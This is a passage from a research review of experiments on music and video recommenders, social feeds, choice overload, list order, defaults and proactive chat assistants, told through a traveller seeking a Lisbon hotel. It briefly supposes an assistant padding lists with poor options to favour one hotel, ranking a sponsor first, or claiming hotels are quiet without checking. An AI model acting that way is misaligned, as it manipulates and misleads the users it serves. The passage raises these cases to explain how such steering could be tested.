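The first measure of variety was the number of different songs divided by the number of plays. By that measure, the very organic listeners were the most repetitive. In a version calculated hour by hour, they scored 0.28 on average and the other groups between 0.38 and 0.41.

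The two results are compatible because Spotify's score measures how varied a person's music is, while Deezer's measures how often they replay it. Someone who plays the same forty songs all year, from Bach to heavy metal, is a generalist by Spotify's score and highly repetitive by Deezer's. People who use a streaming service as their own record collection may well listen this way.

The second measure was the popularity of the artists. The 73 most popular artists accounted for a quarter of all plays, but only 17% in the algorithmic group and 29% in both the editorial and very organic groups. Deezer's algorithms therefore led listeners away from the most popular artists while its editors led listeners towards them, which is not what one would expect from Fleder and Hosanagar's model of popularity-driven recommenders. Each group also repeated songs most in the mode it used most, and explored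 more in the others. Villermet and colleagues conclude that no single answer holds for all listeners, and propose the term "filter niches" instead of "filter bubbles".

They also compared the subscribers with French radio. The pop station NRJ scored 0.03 on the hourly measure, far below even the very organic group, while the public station FIP scored 0.60, above all four groups. A recommender that seems narrow compared with a search box can still offer more variety than the radio station it replaced.

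In both studies, "organic" serves as the baseline for what people would do without recommendations. Shakespeare and Roth (2021), in *Tracing Affordance and Item Adoption on Music Streaming Platforms*, cast doubt on that baseline. They studied 2,701 people who joined Deezer in September 2017 and used it regularly for two years. They counted a song as adopted if a listener first got it through a recommendation and later chose to play it. They weighted each adoption by one over the square root of the number of times the software had already played the song, so an adoption after four recommended plays counted as half.

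Very organic listeners had an adoption rate of 0.25 for algorithmic recommendations. Each song counts for at most one, so on average they later chose at least a quarter of the songs the algorithm had introduced. The rate was only 0.09 for the heaviest users of algorithms, who Shakespeare and Roth suggest let recommendations play like a radio. Even so, adopted songs made up a larger share of what heavy users chose for themselves, because they had heard so many recommendations.

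When Shakespeare and Roth credited each play to the mode that first brought the listener the song, every group looked less self-directed than before. Some adoptions are probably coincidences, since a listener may have heard the song in a café and searched for it. But if suggestions led to even half of them, Spotify's organic plays in 2019 must also have included many songs that the software had once suggested.

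Their data also show how alike the songs sounded, measured by distance on a map built from the audio. The average distance between songs was 0.30 for the algorithmic group, who used recommendations most, and 0.28 for very organic listeners. The groups hardly differed, though the algorithmic group's songs varied slightly more in sound.

### People choose how they listen

All of these comparisons have a selection problem, because people decide when to search and when to let the software choose. Suppose half of listeners are adventurous and play eight genres a month, and the other half are settled and play two, whichever mode they use. If 80% of the adventurous listeners but only 20% of the settled ones mostly search, the people who mostly search will average 6.8 genres and the others 3.2. A log would show a gap of 3.6 genres, even though switching modes would not change how many genres anyone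 plays.

Anderson and colleagues partly avoid this problem by comparing each subscriber's organic listening with her own programmed listening. But the same person picks a mode to suit the occasion. She might put on a narrow playlist of quiet piano music because that is all she wants to hear while she works, and search when she wants something else. In *Do algorithms keep playing the same old song?*, Koppe (2021) quotes Thomas Louail, one of the Deezer researchers, as saying that the researchers knew nothing at that stage about listeners' expectations or the contexts in which they used the tools.

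Recommenders make the problem worse because they also select who sees each title. Netflix subscribers who are recommended a title are much more likely to watch it than the average subscriber who isn't, but the software recommends titles to people who are predicted to like them. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* divides this difference into parts using a model fitted to two million American users. About 51% arises because those people were more likely to watch the title anyway, another 42% because a recommendation affects them more than it would an average user, and only about 7% is the effect of recommending the title to an average user. This split assumes that recommendations are random among users and titles that are identical in the software's data. The model predicted fairly well how viewing shifted between titles in a separate randomised experiment, with a correlation of 0.86.

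Logs also contain little data about whatever the software seldom shows. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a short-video platform that tried to get people to go to bed. For a randomly chosen group of users, it gave extra prominence between 1 and 5 a.m. to clips of celebrities urging viewers to rest. During the campaign week, that group's late-night use rose by 14.75% and its overall use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for weeks afterwards.

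Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the software had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos. It rarely showed them any, so it collected little evidence that could correct the mistake. The campaign supplied that evidence, and the software recommended more celebrity content after the campaign ended. Anyone reading the earlier logs would have concluded that these users had little interest in celebrities.

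### The filter bubble in trials

In his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*, which gave the fear of narrowing its usual name, the activist Eli Pariser argued that personalised services would surround people with more of what they already liked or believed. In 2014 Nguyen and colleagues published one of the first tests of this idea on individual users, using records from the film-rating site MovieLens. The films that the site recommended to a person became slightly more alike over time. But the range of films people watched narrowed less among those who followed the recommendations than among those who ignored them, and the followers gave the films they watched higher ratings. Some narrowing evidently happens without recommendations. As with the music logs, though, users chose for themselves whether to follow the recommendations, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

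Randomised trials remove self-selection, but their results still conflict. Lee and Hosanagar (2019) compared customers of an online retailer who saw recommendations with customers who saw none. Recommendations left the variety of each customer's purchases unchanged or slightly higher, but made purchases across the whole population less varied. On Spotify, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) found in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* that recommendations made each user's listening less varied, but made listening across the whole population more varied.

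The trial ran for two weeks in April and May 2019 in 17 countries, with 852,937 paying users who had never played a podcast on the service. All of them saw ten suggestions on a shelf called "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the app's home screen. For one group, a neural network picked the ten from each person's music history and demographic details. The other group saw the ten most popular podcasts among users of the same gender, age bracket and country.

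Personalisation raised the number of podcasts streamed per user by 28.90%, from a very low base of about 0.08 over the two weeks. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, individual diversity (entropy over 13 categories) was 11.51% lower, meaning that each person's listening was narrower on average. Aggregate diversity (how far listeners' mixes of categories differed from the average mix) was 5.96% higher, meaning that listeners were less like one another. The three viewers in the earlier example showed the same pattern.

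The fall in individual diversity needs care, because across all users it rose by 21.16%. Both figures are correct. People who play no podcasts have an entropy of zero, so drawing in new listeners raises the average for everyone even if those listeners have narrow tastes. Some invented numbers show how this works:

| | Popular podcasts | Personalised podcasts |
|---|---|---|
| Users in the group | 100 | 100 |
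| Users who play any podcast | 10 | 14 |
| Average entropy among those who play | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Average entropy among all 100 | 0.060 | 0.074 |

Entropy here is 12% lower among listeners and 24% higher among all users. The four extra listeners might each have tried only one podcast, in which case nobody's listening narrowed. Holtz and colleagues therefore call the 11.51% figure non-causal. They also estimate the effect on people who would have played a podcast under either version, and find that entropy fell for them too. This estimate is better evidence of narrowing, but it relies on inferring who those people are from little more than age, gender and account age.

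Recommendations also affected what people found for themselves. Users with the personalised shelf streamed 10.47% more podcasts from other parts of the app, such as search and their own libraries. Those who streamed there chose from a slightly narrower range of categories, with entropy 3.31% lower. Unlike the effects of the sleep reminders, these effects shrank quickly once the trial ended. This may be because Spotify had drawn up its podcast lists beforehand and did not update them as people responded, and because it gave the personalised shelf to everyone within weeks.

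The two trials may differ on aggregate diversity because their comparison groups differed. Lee and Hosanagar's group in the retail trial saw no recommendations, while the group in Holtz and colleagues' Spotify trial saw what was in effect a best-seller list. In Fleder and Hosanagar's simulations, recommenders spread sales out when they replaced such a list. Consistent with this, personalisation spread streams more evenly across Spotify's 1,000 most-streamed podcasts, lowering the Gini coefficient from 0.692 to 0.642. The trials' disagreement on individual diversity may have more to do with measurement, because the Spotify trial counted categories and the retail trial counted products.

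### A better recommender and a tab for everyone

The software tested in the Spotify and retail trials is now out of date. Aridor and colleagues report a much more recent trial, which followed 8.56 million Netflix subscribers for 60 days between February and April 2025. One group kept the recommender as it stood at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix released during the trial, such as new model designs and different weights on plays and thumbs-up ratings.

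The improved software recommended the most popular titles less. Concentration, measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, fell by 5.7% for recommendations and by 1.2% for plays. Plays moved away from the top 5% of titles, mostly to those in the upper middle of the popularity range, and the bottom half of the catalogue gained almost nothing. Aridor and colleagues argue that older recommenders suggest hits when they have too little data to match a person with anything else. Better software needs less data, so moderately popular titles benefit first, while obscure ones still have too few viewers for it to learn from.

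Viewing time rose by 0.37% and the number of different titles per person by 1.2%. Engagement and variety can therefore increase together, at least by this measure, though a subscriber could watch more titles within one genre. The effect on satisfaction is less clear. People gave 0.57% more thumbs-up ratings in total, but the share of their plays that earned one fell slightly, perhaps because they were starting titles they would otherwise have skipped. The effects are small because the groups differed only by two months of routine updates. All the authors worked at Netflix, and outsiders cannot easily repeat the trial.

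Suggestions can change what people do even when they aren't personalized. In June 2018 the discussion site Reddit added a News tab to its iPhone app but not its Android app. The tab showed every user popular posts from the same selected news communities. *News Feeds and User Engagement* (Moehring, 2022) uses this as a natural experiment, comparing how the two groups' habits changed after the launch. Users weren't randomly assigned to phones, so the result depends on the assumption that both groups would have followed the same trend without the tab. Their trends were mostly similar in the year before the launch.

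The tab made iPhone users 3.5% more likely to post in the featured communities in a given month. Their posts also became more varied, with entropy up 12.0% across news topics and 8.2% across the political leanings of the publishers they discussed. These gains in variety were modest, at 3.8% and 7.7% of the largest increase possible with the same number of posts. Posting is also a poor measure of reading, since most readers never comment. The roughly 37,000 people in the sample had all posted in a forum about Reddit's own apps, so they were unlikely to be typical users.

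Moehring's April 2022 version found that some of the new posts, especially on politics, drew more downvotes than upvotes. In a revision that August, Moehring concluded that the new engagement did not differ meaningfully in quality from the old. This makes it less likely that the increase in variety came mainly from bad comments. The increase came from adding a shared tab alongside the personalised feed, so it doesn't show what would happen if Reddit removed personalisation.

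### Newest first or most engaging first

A simple alternative to personalised ranking on social networks is to show the newest posts first. When the posts come from accounts a user follows, she has at least chosen the sources. Most experiments that compare the two kinds of feed are about politics.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one raised engagement and made political opinions more conservative, for example on the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after it was turned off.

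That asymmetry may help explain an older result. Bocconi University's *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics Right?* describes a study during the 2020 American election in which researchers working with Meta turned off Facebook's algorithm for some users and found no measurable effect on their political attitudes. Nature Asia points out that researchers could not determine from such studies whether earlier exposure had already shaped people's views. Earlier recommendations had helped shape both the lists of accounts people follow and organic listening on Deezer, even though both look like users' own choices.

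Researchers could build their own feeds on Bluesky, a smaller network with an open design. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an eight-week trial with 2,000 American users around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, another showed the newest first, and a third made extremely frequent posters and posts likely to be toxic less prominent. The engagement feed showed roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it.

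The engagement feed did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared, but it led them to see their network as more hostile to the other party. After the election, users of the third feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did. Bluesky's users lean left, and an election is an unusual time, so these effects may be larger or smaller on other networks or at other times.

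The effect of changing a ranking on time spent also varies by platform. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, written by the organisers of a trial on three networks, reports that alternative rankings typically reduced time spent on Facebook and Reddit and increased it on X. The organisers say they don't know why.

### What people click and what they say they want

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports a February 2023 study of 806 Twitter users. Researchers collected the first ten tweets that each user's personalised feed would have shown and the first ten from a chronological feed, then asked the user to rate tweets from both in random order. The personalised feed contained more angry and partisan tweets, and users did not prefer the political tweets it had selected.

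What people say they want can differ widely from what they engage with. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged news posts into the feed they wanted, and researchers compared the result with a feed that ranked posts from the same pool for engagement. The participants' feeds matched the engagement feed less closely than a random order did, so participants must have tended to put near the top what the engagement ranking put lower down. They said they preferred high-quality sources, but the posts they engaged with showed no such preference.

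Stated preferences may not be people's real ones, because people may want to seem like readers of serious news. The sociologist Philippe Coulangeon, who worked on the Deezer project, told Koppe that he preferred listening records to surveys because respondents alter their answers depending on what they think should be highlighted. Clicks have the opposite weakness. They can reflect impulses that people would rather not act on, as with the chip-eating guest in Kleinberg and colleagues' example. Bluesky's enjoyment ratings are more useful than either, because people were randomly assigned a feed and rated it after using it for weeks.

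A platform can serve users' stated preferences without losing much engagement. Moehring (2024), in *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement*, estimated that a Reddit news feed designed to favour credible publishers as strongly as possible would lose 5.0% of its engagement. A milder version would lose 2.0% and still raise the share of the average user's engagement that goes to highly credible publishers by 6.8 percentage points.

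### Trials without a browsing group

Most of these trials compare one way of showing suggestions with another. Spotify's comparison group saw a shelf of popular podcasts, and Netflix's had slightly older software. A chronological feed is closer to browsing for yourself, but its readers still scroll through whatever arrives. Among the trials described here, only Lee and Hosanagar's removed recommendations. Its participants were shopping for products, and the shop presumably still decided the order of its search results.

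A direct test would give some people a search box and filters and others a feed, with the same catalogue for both. It would record what each person could have seen as well as what they chose. Companies have little reason to run such a test. According to *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Netflix would lose 12% of its engagement if it recommended only what is popular and 16% if it recommended titles at random, which would hardly increase variety.

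Nearly all the evidence also comes from media, where a bad choice does little harm. A subscriber who dislikes a song skips it within seconds, and the software learns from the skip. The Lisbon traveller has already paid for three nights when she discovers that the street is noisy after dark. She may not book another hotel for a year, so an assistant has far fewer of her choices to learn from than a music service has. She also needs variety within her shortlist of three, because she will book only one hotel, while a music subscriber can find variety over months of listening.

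## Experiments on how many options to show, in what order and with what controls

Under the search model, the Lisbon traveller should read about six hotel listings before choosing, but the model leaves out choice overload. Since 2000, psychologists have tested whether extra options make people less likely to choose anything, or less happy with what they choose. Others have tested how much choices depend on the order of a list, a preselected option and whether people can adjust the list themselves.

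### Six jams or twenty-four

In the best-known experiment, the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting table with either 6 or 24 exotic jams in an upscale California grocery store. Everyone who stopped got a coupon for $1 off any jam of the same brand. Of the shoppers who passed the table, 60% stopped when it had 24 jams and 40% when it had 6. But only 3% of those who stopped at the larger display bought a jam, compared with 30% at the smaller one. Overall, about 2% of the shoppers who passed the larger display bought jam, compared with about 12% for the smaller one.

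Iyengar and Lepper also had people choose from 6 or 30 chocolates. People with 30 enjoyed choosing more but found it harder and more frustrating. They rated the chocolate they picked 5.5 out of 7, compared with 6.3 in the other group. Only 12% of them took a box of chocolates instead of money as payment, compared with 48% of those who had chosen from 6. Measuring only how much people enjoyed choosing would have favoured the larger selection.

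Benjamin Scheibehenne later repeated the jam experiment with 504 people in an upscale German supermarket and found practically no difference between the two displays. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) then pooled 50 published and unpublished experiments with 5,036 participants. It reports each result as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, where a positive number indicates choice overload. The original jam study had a *d* of 0.77 and the German one 0.02. The average across all 50 experiments was also 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12.

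Journal articles reported more choice overload than unpublished manuscripts, and later experiments found less of it than earlier ones. Both patterns suggest that the early, striking results were more likely to be published.

### Who is overloaded

The average may be zero because long lists help some people and harm others, rather than because the number of options never matters. Several of the pooled experiments compared the same long and short lists under two conditions, and their results favour this explanation.

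| Options compared | Easier condition | *d* | Harder condition | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 16 chocolates | Chooser has an ideal in mind | −0.36 | No ideal in mind | 0.72 |
| 6 or 30 pencils | One attribute | −0.12 | Six attributes | 0.81 |
| 6 or 30 MP3 players | Four attributes | −0.28 | Nine attributes | 0.54 |
| 6 or 30 chocolates | No time pressure | 0.08 | Time pressure | 1.21 |

These were small experiments (the last row had 21 people in each condition), so the exact effect sizes are unreliable. The chocolate result in the first row held up in two further experiments by the same researcher, Alexander Chernev. In all three, people with an ideal in mind did better with the larger set and people without one did worse. None of the six results is close to zero, but their simple average is only 0.13 because the positive and negative effects partly cancel out.

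*When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload* (Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman, 2015) examined such differences in a meta-analysis of 99 observations and 7,202 participants. It found that overload is more likely when the options are hard to compare, the task is difficult, people are unsure of their preferences or they want to minimise effort. The overall effect of a larger assortment was statistically significant after accounting for these four factors. *Choice averse behavior and sampling risk* (Ong, 2021), a field experiment with shoppers, similarly found that adding varieties could raise or lower sales, depending on how popular the product line was.

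The traveller meets some of these conditions. She is using an assistant to save effort, and she may not know Lisbon's districts. But she knows she wants somewhere on a quiet street for under €150, which should make a longer list easier to handle.

Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*, explain how real overload can produce such contradictory results. Suppose a person's satisfaction rises with the number of options up to some best number, then falls at the same rate. If her best number is 8, she will be happier with 6 options than with 24. If it is 20, she will be happier with 24. If it is 15, she will be equally happy with 6 and 24, and an experiment that compares only those two will find no difference, even though she would prefer 15 to either.

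Zhang and Xu argue that the conflicting published results fit a curve of this shape whose peak moves from one situation to another. Familiarity with the options probably moves the peak towards longer lists, and time pressure towards shorter ones. If Zhang and Xu are right, a fixed rule such as "always show three" will suit some users and frustrate others.

Most of this research used lists much longer than a chat assistant would offer. The average experiment in Scheibehenne and colleagues' collection compared about 7 options with 34. Only three of the results came from comparing three options with ten or twelve. One, with 69 people choosing among various products, showed overload (*d* = 0.48). The other two showed slight opposite effects, one with 60 people choosing chocolates (−0.17) and one with 280 choosing red wine (−0.08). The average of the three, weighted by sample size, is almost exactly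 zero.

These experiments give an assistant no general reason to prefer three options to ten. The results for pencils and MP3 players suggest that the amount of detail about each option may matter more than the number of options. If they carry over to shorter lists, ten hotels described only by price and street noise could be easier to choose from than ten described by nine facts each.

### Two products or four

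Long, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The choice overload effect in online recommender systems*, found overload in much shorter lists. They ran a two-month field experiment in 2020 on the shopping sites of the Chinese company Alibaba. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers*, shoppers who asked a seller about a product and didn't buy within five minutes got an automatic message. The message showed that product alone or with one, two or three similar ones picked by an algorithm.

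More than 1.6 million people saw the messages. They were most likely to buy something when a message showed two products, and less likely when it showed three or four. The drop was steeper for expensive items and on working days. Overload was less of a risk for clothing.

This is the strongest evidence that three options can be too many, and hotels are expensive items. But these shoppers hadn't asked for alternatives. As much as 64% of the fall in purchases came from fewer people clicking on anything in the message. The traveller has asked for hotels and will presumably read the answer, so much of that loss may not occur in a chat. Purchases also measure the seller's success better than the buyer's. Someone who decides not to buy after seeing four products may have made a good decision.

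Clicks are just as hard to interpret. *Exploring Choice Overload in Related-Article Recommendations in Digital Libraries* (2017) analysed 3.4 million recommendations and found that lists of ten articles drew only about twice as many clicks as single recommendations. Choice overload could explain this, but so could simpler causes. The tenth article is usually a worse match than the first, and a reader who has found one useful article may not need another.

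### Many good options

An assistant's list differs from a shelf of jams because software has already removed the poor options. Willemsen, Knijnenburg and colleagues, in *Using latent features diversification to reduce choice difficulty in recommendation lists*, point out that this makes choice overload more likely, because the remaining items are all attractive and none is clearly the best. They describe a 2010 experiment by Bollen and colleagues in which people chose a film from one of three personalised lists: their top 5, their top 20, or their top 5 followed by 15 lower-ranked films.

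People found the top 20 more attractive than the top 5 but also harder to choose from, and they put more effort into comparing the films. The greater attractiveness and difficulty cancelled out, and satisfaction with the chosen film was about the same for all three lists. The third list was as long as the top 20 but easier to choose from, so the difficulty seems to have come from the number of good films rather than the length of the list.

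A chat assistant could therefore make a list of ten hotels easier to handle by including seven that the traveller will reject at a glance, but she would have only three real alternatives. The seven poor options would also make whichever hotel the assistant favoured look better by comparison.

Making the options more varied is a more honest remedy. Willemsen, Knijnenburg and colleagues gave each participant three lists of films with similar predicted ratings but different degrees of variety. For the least varied list, the software took the films closest to the centre of that person's best recommendations. For the most varied, it started at the centre and kept adding the film furthest from those already on the list. People found the more varied lists more attractive and easier to choose from.

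On his page *User Experience of Recommender Systems*, co-author Bart Knijnenburg sums up the wider research as showing that a small, varied set can make choosing easier without lowering satisfaction. This supports the earlier calculation, in which one riverside hotel was worth more to the traveller than a third hotel in the old town.

The layout of the options may matter less. In *Examining Choice Overload across Single-list and Multi-list User Interfaces*, 150 people chose recipes from a single list, a grid or several rows like those on Netflix. The three groups did not differ in how difficult they found the choice or how satisfied they were with it.

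### First on the list

People usually read lists from the top and often stop before the end. A good search engine puts the best results first, so researchers have to change the order to separate the effect of position from the effect of quality. In an eye-tracking experiment published in 2007, Bing Pan and colleagues rearranged some of Google's results without telling the students using them. The students strongly favoured links near the top, even when the descriptions lower down were more relevant.

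A 2018 analysis by the economist Raluca Ursu used a similar test, in which the travel site Expedia had shown some visitors hotels in random order. A hotel's position affected whether people clicked on it, but not whether they booked it once they had opened its page. This suggests that order mainly affects which options people look at. It should therefore matter a great deal in a list of 600 hotels and less in a chat with three, where the traveller can easily read every entry.

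Order can still matter when people see every name. Ohio rotates the order of candidates' names on the ballot from precinct to precinct, which creates a natural experiment. Joanne Miller and Jon Krosnick examined 118 races from 1992 and found an order effect in 48% of them. The effect nearly always favoured the first name, by about 2.5 percentage points on average, and was stronger when the ballot did not list party affiliations. Voters who knew little about the candidates apparently used the order as a tie-breaker. A traveller choosing among three hotels that seem equally good could do the same, so an assistant that always puts a sponsor first would gain bookings even from people who read the whole list.

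### Preselected options

A default is the option people get if they do nothing. In a 2003 online experiment, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people whether they would be organ donors. When people had to choose without a default, 79% agreed to donate. When the default was not to donate, 42% chose to become donors, and when the default was to donate, 82% kept it. Compared with having no default, the default of not donating therefore changed people's answers much more than the default of donating did.

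In 2019, Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 studies of defaults, with 73,675 participants in total, and found an average effect size (*d*) of 0.68. Roughly, this means that if half of people choose an option when they have to select it themselves, about three quarters end up with it when it is preselected. The results varied widely. Defaults were more effective when people took them as a recommendation or felt that they already had the preselected option.

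Chat assistants can easily produce both conditions. When an assistant says "I'd take the second hotel. Shall I book it?", it is recommending that hotel, and the traveller can accept with one word, while choosing another takes more thought and typing. The effect could be similar to preselecting the second hotel, in which case the assistant's recommendation and offer to book would influence the choice far more than the order of the three hotels.

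Researchers disagree about how well nudges work, which affects how much to trust the figure of 0.68. Nudges are changes to how options are presented that leave all of them available. In 2022, Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 publications on nudges and reported an average *d* of 0.43. Interventions that changed the structure of a decision, including defaults, had larger effects than those that only gave information. Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data, correcting for publication bias (the tendency of journals to print successes and leave out failures), and found an average of 0.04.

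To see how publication bias could have such a large effect, suppose many teams test a nudge that does nothing, each with two groups of 50 people. By chance, a few will find a statistically significant benefit. If journals publish only those studies, the average published effect will be a *d* of about 0.47.

Results from two American "nudge units", teams that test such changes for government agencies, are less exposed to this problem because they include failed trials. DellaVigna and Linos (2022) obtained the results of 126 trials covering 23 million people. The nudges raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 points in a sample of academic papers. DellaVigna and Linos attributed about 70% of the gap to selective publication.

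Both results are compatible with defaults working. Maier and colleagues found that effects still varied a good deal after the correction, so some nudges may be effective even if the average one is not. Very few of the nudge units' trials tested defaults, and most tested changes like rewording a letter or sending a reminder. Unlike a reworded letter, a default takes effect when people do nothing. The true average effect of defaults is probably below 0.68, but it would have to be far smaller before an assistant's designers could ignore it.

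### Sliders that work and sliders that don't

If a list's length, order and defaults all influence what people choose, one answer is to let them change the list. TasteWeights, a music recommender that drew on people's Facebook friends, let users decide how much weight to give each friend and each item they liked. It could also show a diagram of how those friends and items led to the recommendations. In an online experiment with 267 people, Knijnenburg and three colleagues tested the adjustable weights and the diagram separately. Knijnenburg reports that each improved users' understanding of the system, their perceived control, their opinion of the recommendations and their overall satisfaction.

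In 2015, Harper and colleagues tested a simpler control on the film site MovieLens. Users could ask for more or less popular films, or for newer or older ones, and watch the list change. They rated the adjusted recommendations much more positively. They also chose quite different settings, which is a good reason to offer a control, since no single setting would have suited everyone. The ratings are harder to interpret, as people may like a list more simply because they helped shape it.

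In 2018, Vaccaro and colleagues used an experimental social media feed to test whether controls satisfy users even when they don't work. Some users had working controls, while others had controls that altered the feed at random. People were more satisfied with their feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. Many also blamed themselves when the results were not what they expected, including users whose settings had no meaningful effect. The controls acted as placebos, partly because users could not easily check whether the feed had changed as they had asked.

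An experiment can measure perceived control without giving participants any real control. In *Negotiating the Shared Agency between Humans & AI in the Recommender System*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe a plan to randomly assign 500 people to five versions of a news site. One version shows recommendations immediately, and the other four first display a notice about data use. Depending on the version, readers can also refuse to share their data, choose what proportion of their news an algorithm selects, or do both.

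All the readers then see the same 12 headlines, whatever they choose. Those who refuse to share their data also see a note saying that the selection is random. Identical headlines make sense for studying how the process feels, because the news can't cause any difference in the answers. But if readers with the extra settings report feeling more in control, that feeling won't reflect any actual influence over the headlines.

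Satisfaction scores, and even users' answers to a direct question about control, therefore cannot show that users had control. Someone has to check whether the options respond to what users ask for. Users can do this themselves for some requests, such as when the traveller asks for somewhere cheaper and sees at once whether the prices fall. But if she asks for a quieter street, the assistant might swap the three hotels for three others and call them quiet, and she would not find out whether they were until her first night.

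A tester could find out sooner by sending the request many times with the words "quiet street" and many times without them, since answers vary, and comparing measured street noise at the suggested hotels. If the two sets of hotels are equally noisy, her request for quiet worked no better than Vaccaro and colleagues' random controls, however pleased she was with the answer.

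## Experiments on whether the user or the system starts

Sliders and filters do nothing until someone uses them, so they don't help people like those Xie and Qi interviewed, who were tired of their feeds but couldn't say what they wanted instead. It might be better for them if the software started. Most experiments on whether the user or the system should start date from 2026 and are small. They also tend to change several things at once, so it takes care to tell whether people were reacting to who started or to what came next.

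### A feed that comments on itself

Xie and Qi showed their 12 interviewees descriptions of three assistants. One analysed the feed only when the user pressed a button, one commented after several minutes of browsing, and one commented after every refresh or long scroll. Nine interviewees preferred the one that commented after several minutes. One person said that with the button, "I might as well just search", and another said constant comments would feel like someone "looking over my shoulder". The interviewees wanted more comments while browsing idly and fewer while comparing products before a purchase, which is closer to what the Lisbon traveller is doing.

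RED-REC follows the middle version and has four stages. A floating button appears after the user scrolls past about 20 posts. If she taps it, the software opens with an observation, for example that three quarters of her feed is food and fashion but she tends to pause on travel posts. It offers three or four options to click, such as more travel, less food or a surprise, and a text box. If she picks travel, it asks one follow-up question, such as whether she prefers weekend trips, long journeys or just beautiful pictures. Finally, it blends in the new material gradually, replacing 20% to 30% of the posts at each refresh.

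The user therefore still has to tap a button before RED-REC gives her any information. The software controls when this button appears, unlike the one the interviewees disliked.

### Seven categories instead of four

In the main experiment, 28 young adults spent 15 minutes exploring each of three interfaces. All tried a plain feed and a feed with a search bar. Xie and Qi then gave a random half RED-REC. The other half got a chat panel that used the same language model, displayed "How can I help you?" and waited for them to write. Each session began with a feed in which about 80% of the posts came from two or three of 14 categories.

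| Average per person | Feed | Search | User-started chat | RED-REC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories explored | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.1 | 7.4 |
| Gain in entropy (bits) | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 1.24 |
| Seconds until a post from a scarce category | 412 | 198 | 247 | 89 |
| Characters typed | 0 | 18 | 73 | 6 |

RED-REC's users also reported less effort than the chat group, at 2.7 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.5. The median RED-REC user typed nothing, while the median chat user typed 73 characters. In the first exchange, 13 of the 14 RED-REC users only clicked. Of the nine who came back for a third round, four typed something, so the options may have helped people find a direction they could then put into words.

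Part of the gap arose because many people didn't start the chat. Seven of the 14 had not opened it after five minutes. Four of them later said they hadn't known what to say, and three hadn't noticed the icon. If these seven explored only as many categories as people with a plain feed, 2.8 on average, the other seven must have averaged 5.4. On that assumption, about 1.3 of the 3.3-category gap came from people who left the chat closed, and a more visible icon would have reduced that part of the gap.

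The remaining gap of 2.0 categories could have several causes. RED-REC started the conversation, but it also supplied clickable options and a follow-up question, and Xie and Qi list gradual blending as a feature of RED-REC only. To separate the effect of starting from the effect of the options, they would need to test a chat that waits for the user and then offers the same options, and one that starts the conversation but gives the user only an empty text box. The comparisons with the feed and the search bar have another weakness, because everyone used RED-REC or the chat last, after two sessions with repetitive feeds.

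Having the system start did not noticeably reduce perceived control, which averaged 5.1 out of 7 with RED-REC and 4.9 with the chat. With only 14 people in each group, the margin of error on that difference is about 0.8 points either way, so the study could have missed a modest loss of control. "Sense of agency" scores were clearly higher with RED-REC (5.4 versus 4.1), but one of the three questions behind them asked whether people understood why the system recommended what it did, which RED-REC had just explained.

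When Xie and Qi asked the chat group whether they would have preferred the AI to speak first, 11 of the 14 said yes, though elsewhere the paper reports that only five said so explicitly. The experiment took place in one lab session with a fixed collection of 320 posts, and the researchers had deliberately made the feeds repetitive. Xie and Qi's company, Xiaohongshu, would also benefit from such a feature. On a real feed, the novelty might wear off within a week, and people may explore more categories without enjoying them more. RED-REC's users did look at the new posts for 4.8 seconds each, about twice as long as at the original ones, which is an encouraging sign that they enjoyed them.

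### When a music chatbot suggests the next change

An older and larger experiment had a more modest result. Cai, Jin and Chen (2021), in *Critiquing for Music Exploration in Conversational Recommender Systems*, asked 107 people to use a chatbot to find as many types of music as they could and build a playlist of 20 songs. All of them could critique a song themselves, for instance by asking for a faster tempo. For two of the three groups, the chatbot also suggested critiques, such as asking for a slower song, which people accepted or rejected with a click. It made suggestions whenever people asked for them, and also unprompted after they had skipped three songs in a row or listened to five.

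One version of the chatbot picked critiques to suit the listener's tastes, and the other picked them to widen the range of music. Compared with people who could only make their own critiques, those who used the version meant to widen the range rated the recommendations as more diverse (5.25 out of 7 versus 4.40), and those who used the version based on their tastes reported more pleasant surprises (5.22 versus 4.26). All three groups rated their control above 5 on average.

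The playlists themselves differed much less. They contained 2.7 genres new to the listener when people made all the critiques, 2.7 with the taste-based suggestions and 3.1 with the diversity-based ones, and the differences were not statistically significant. The suggestions may have made people more aware of variety without making their playlists much more varied. The task could also have hidden a difference, because it told everyone to explore widely, so people had less need for an assistant to encourage them.

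In the taste-based version, 52% of the songs people liked followed a critique that the chatbot had offered without being asked, but it offered critiques so regularly that many songs were bound to follow one. The average rating of the finished playlists was almost the same in all three groups, between 4.3 and 4.4 out of 5.

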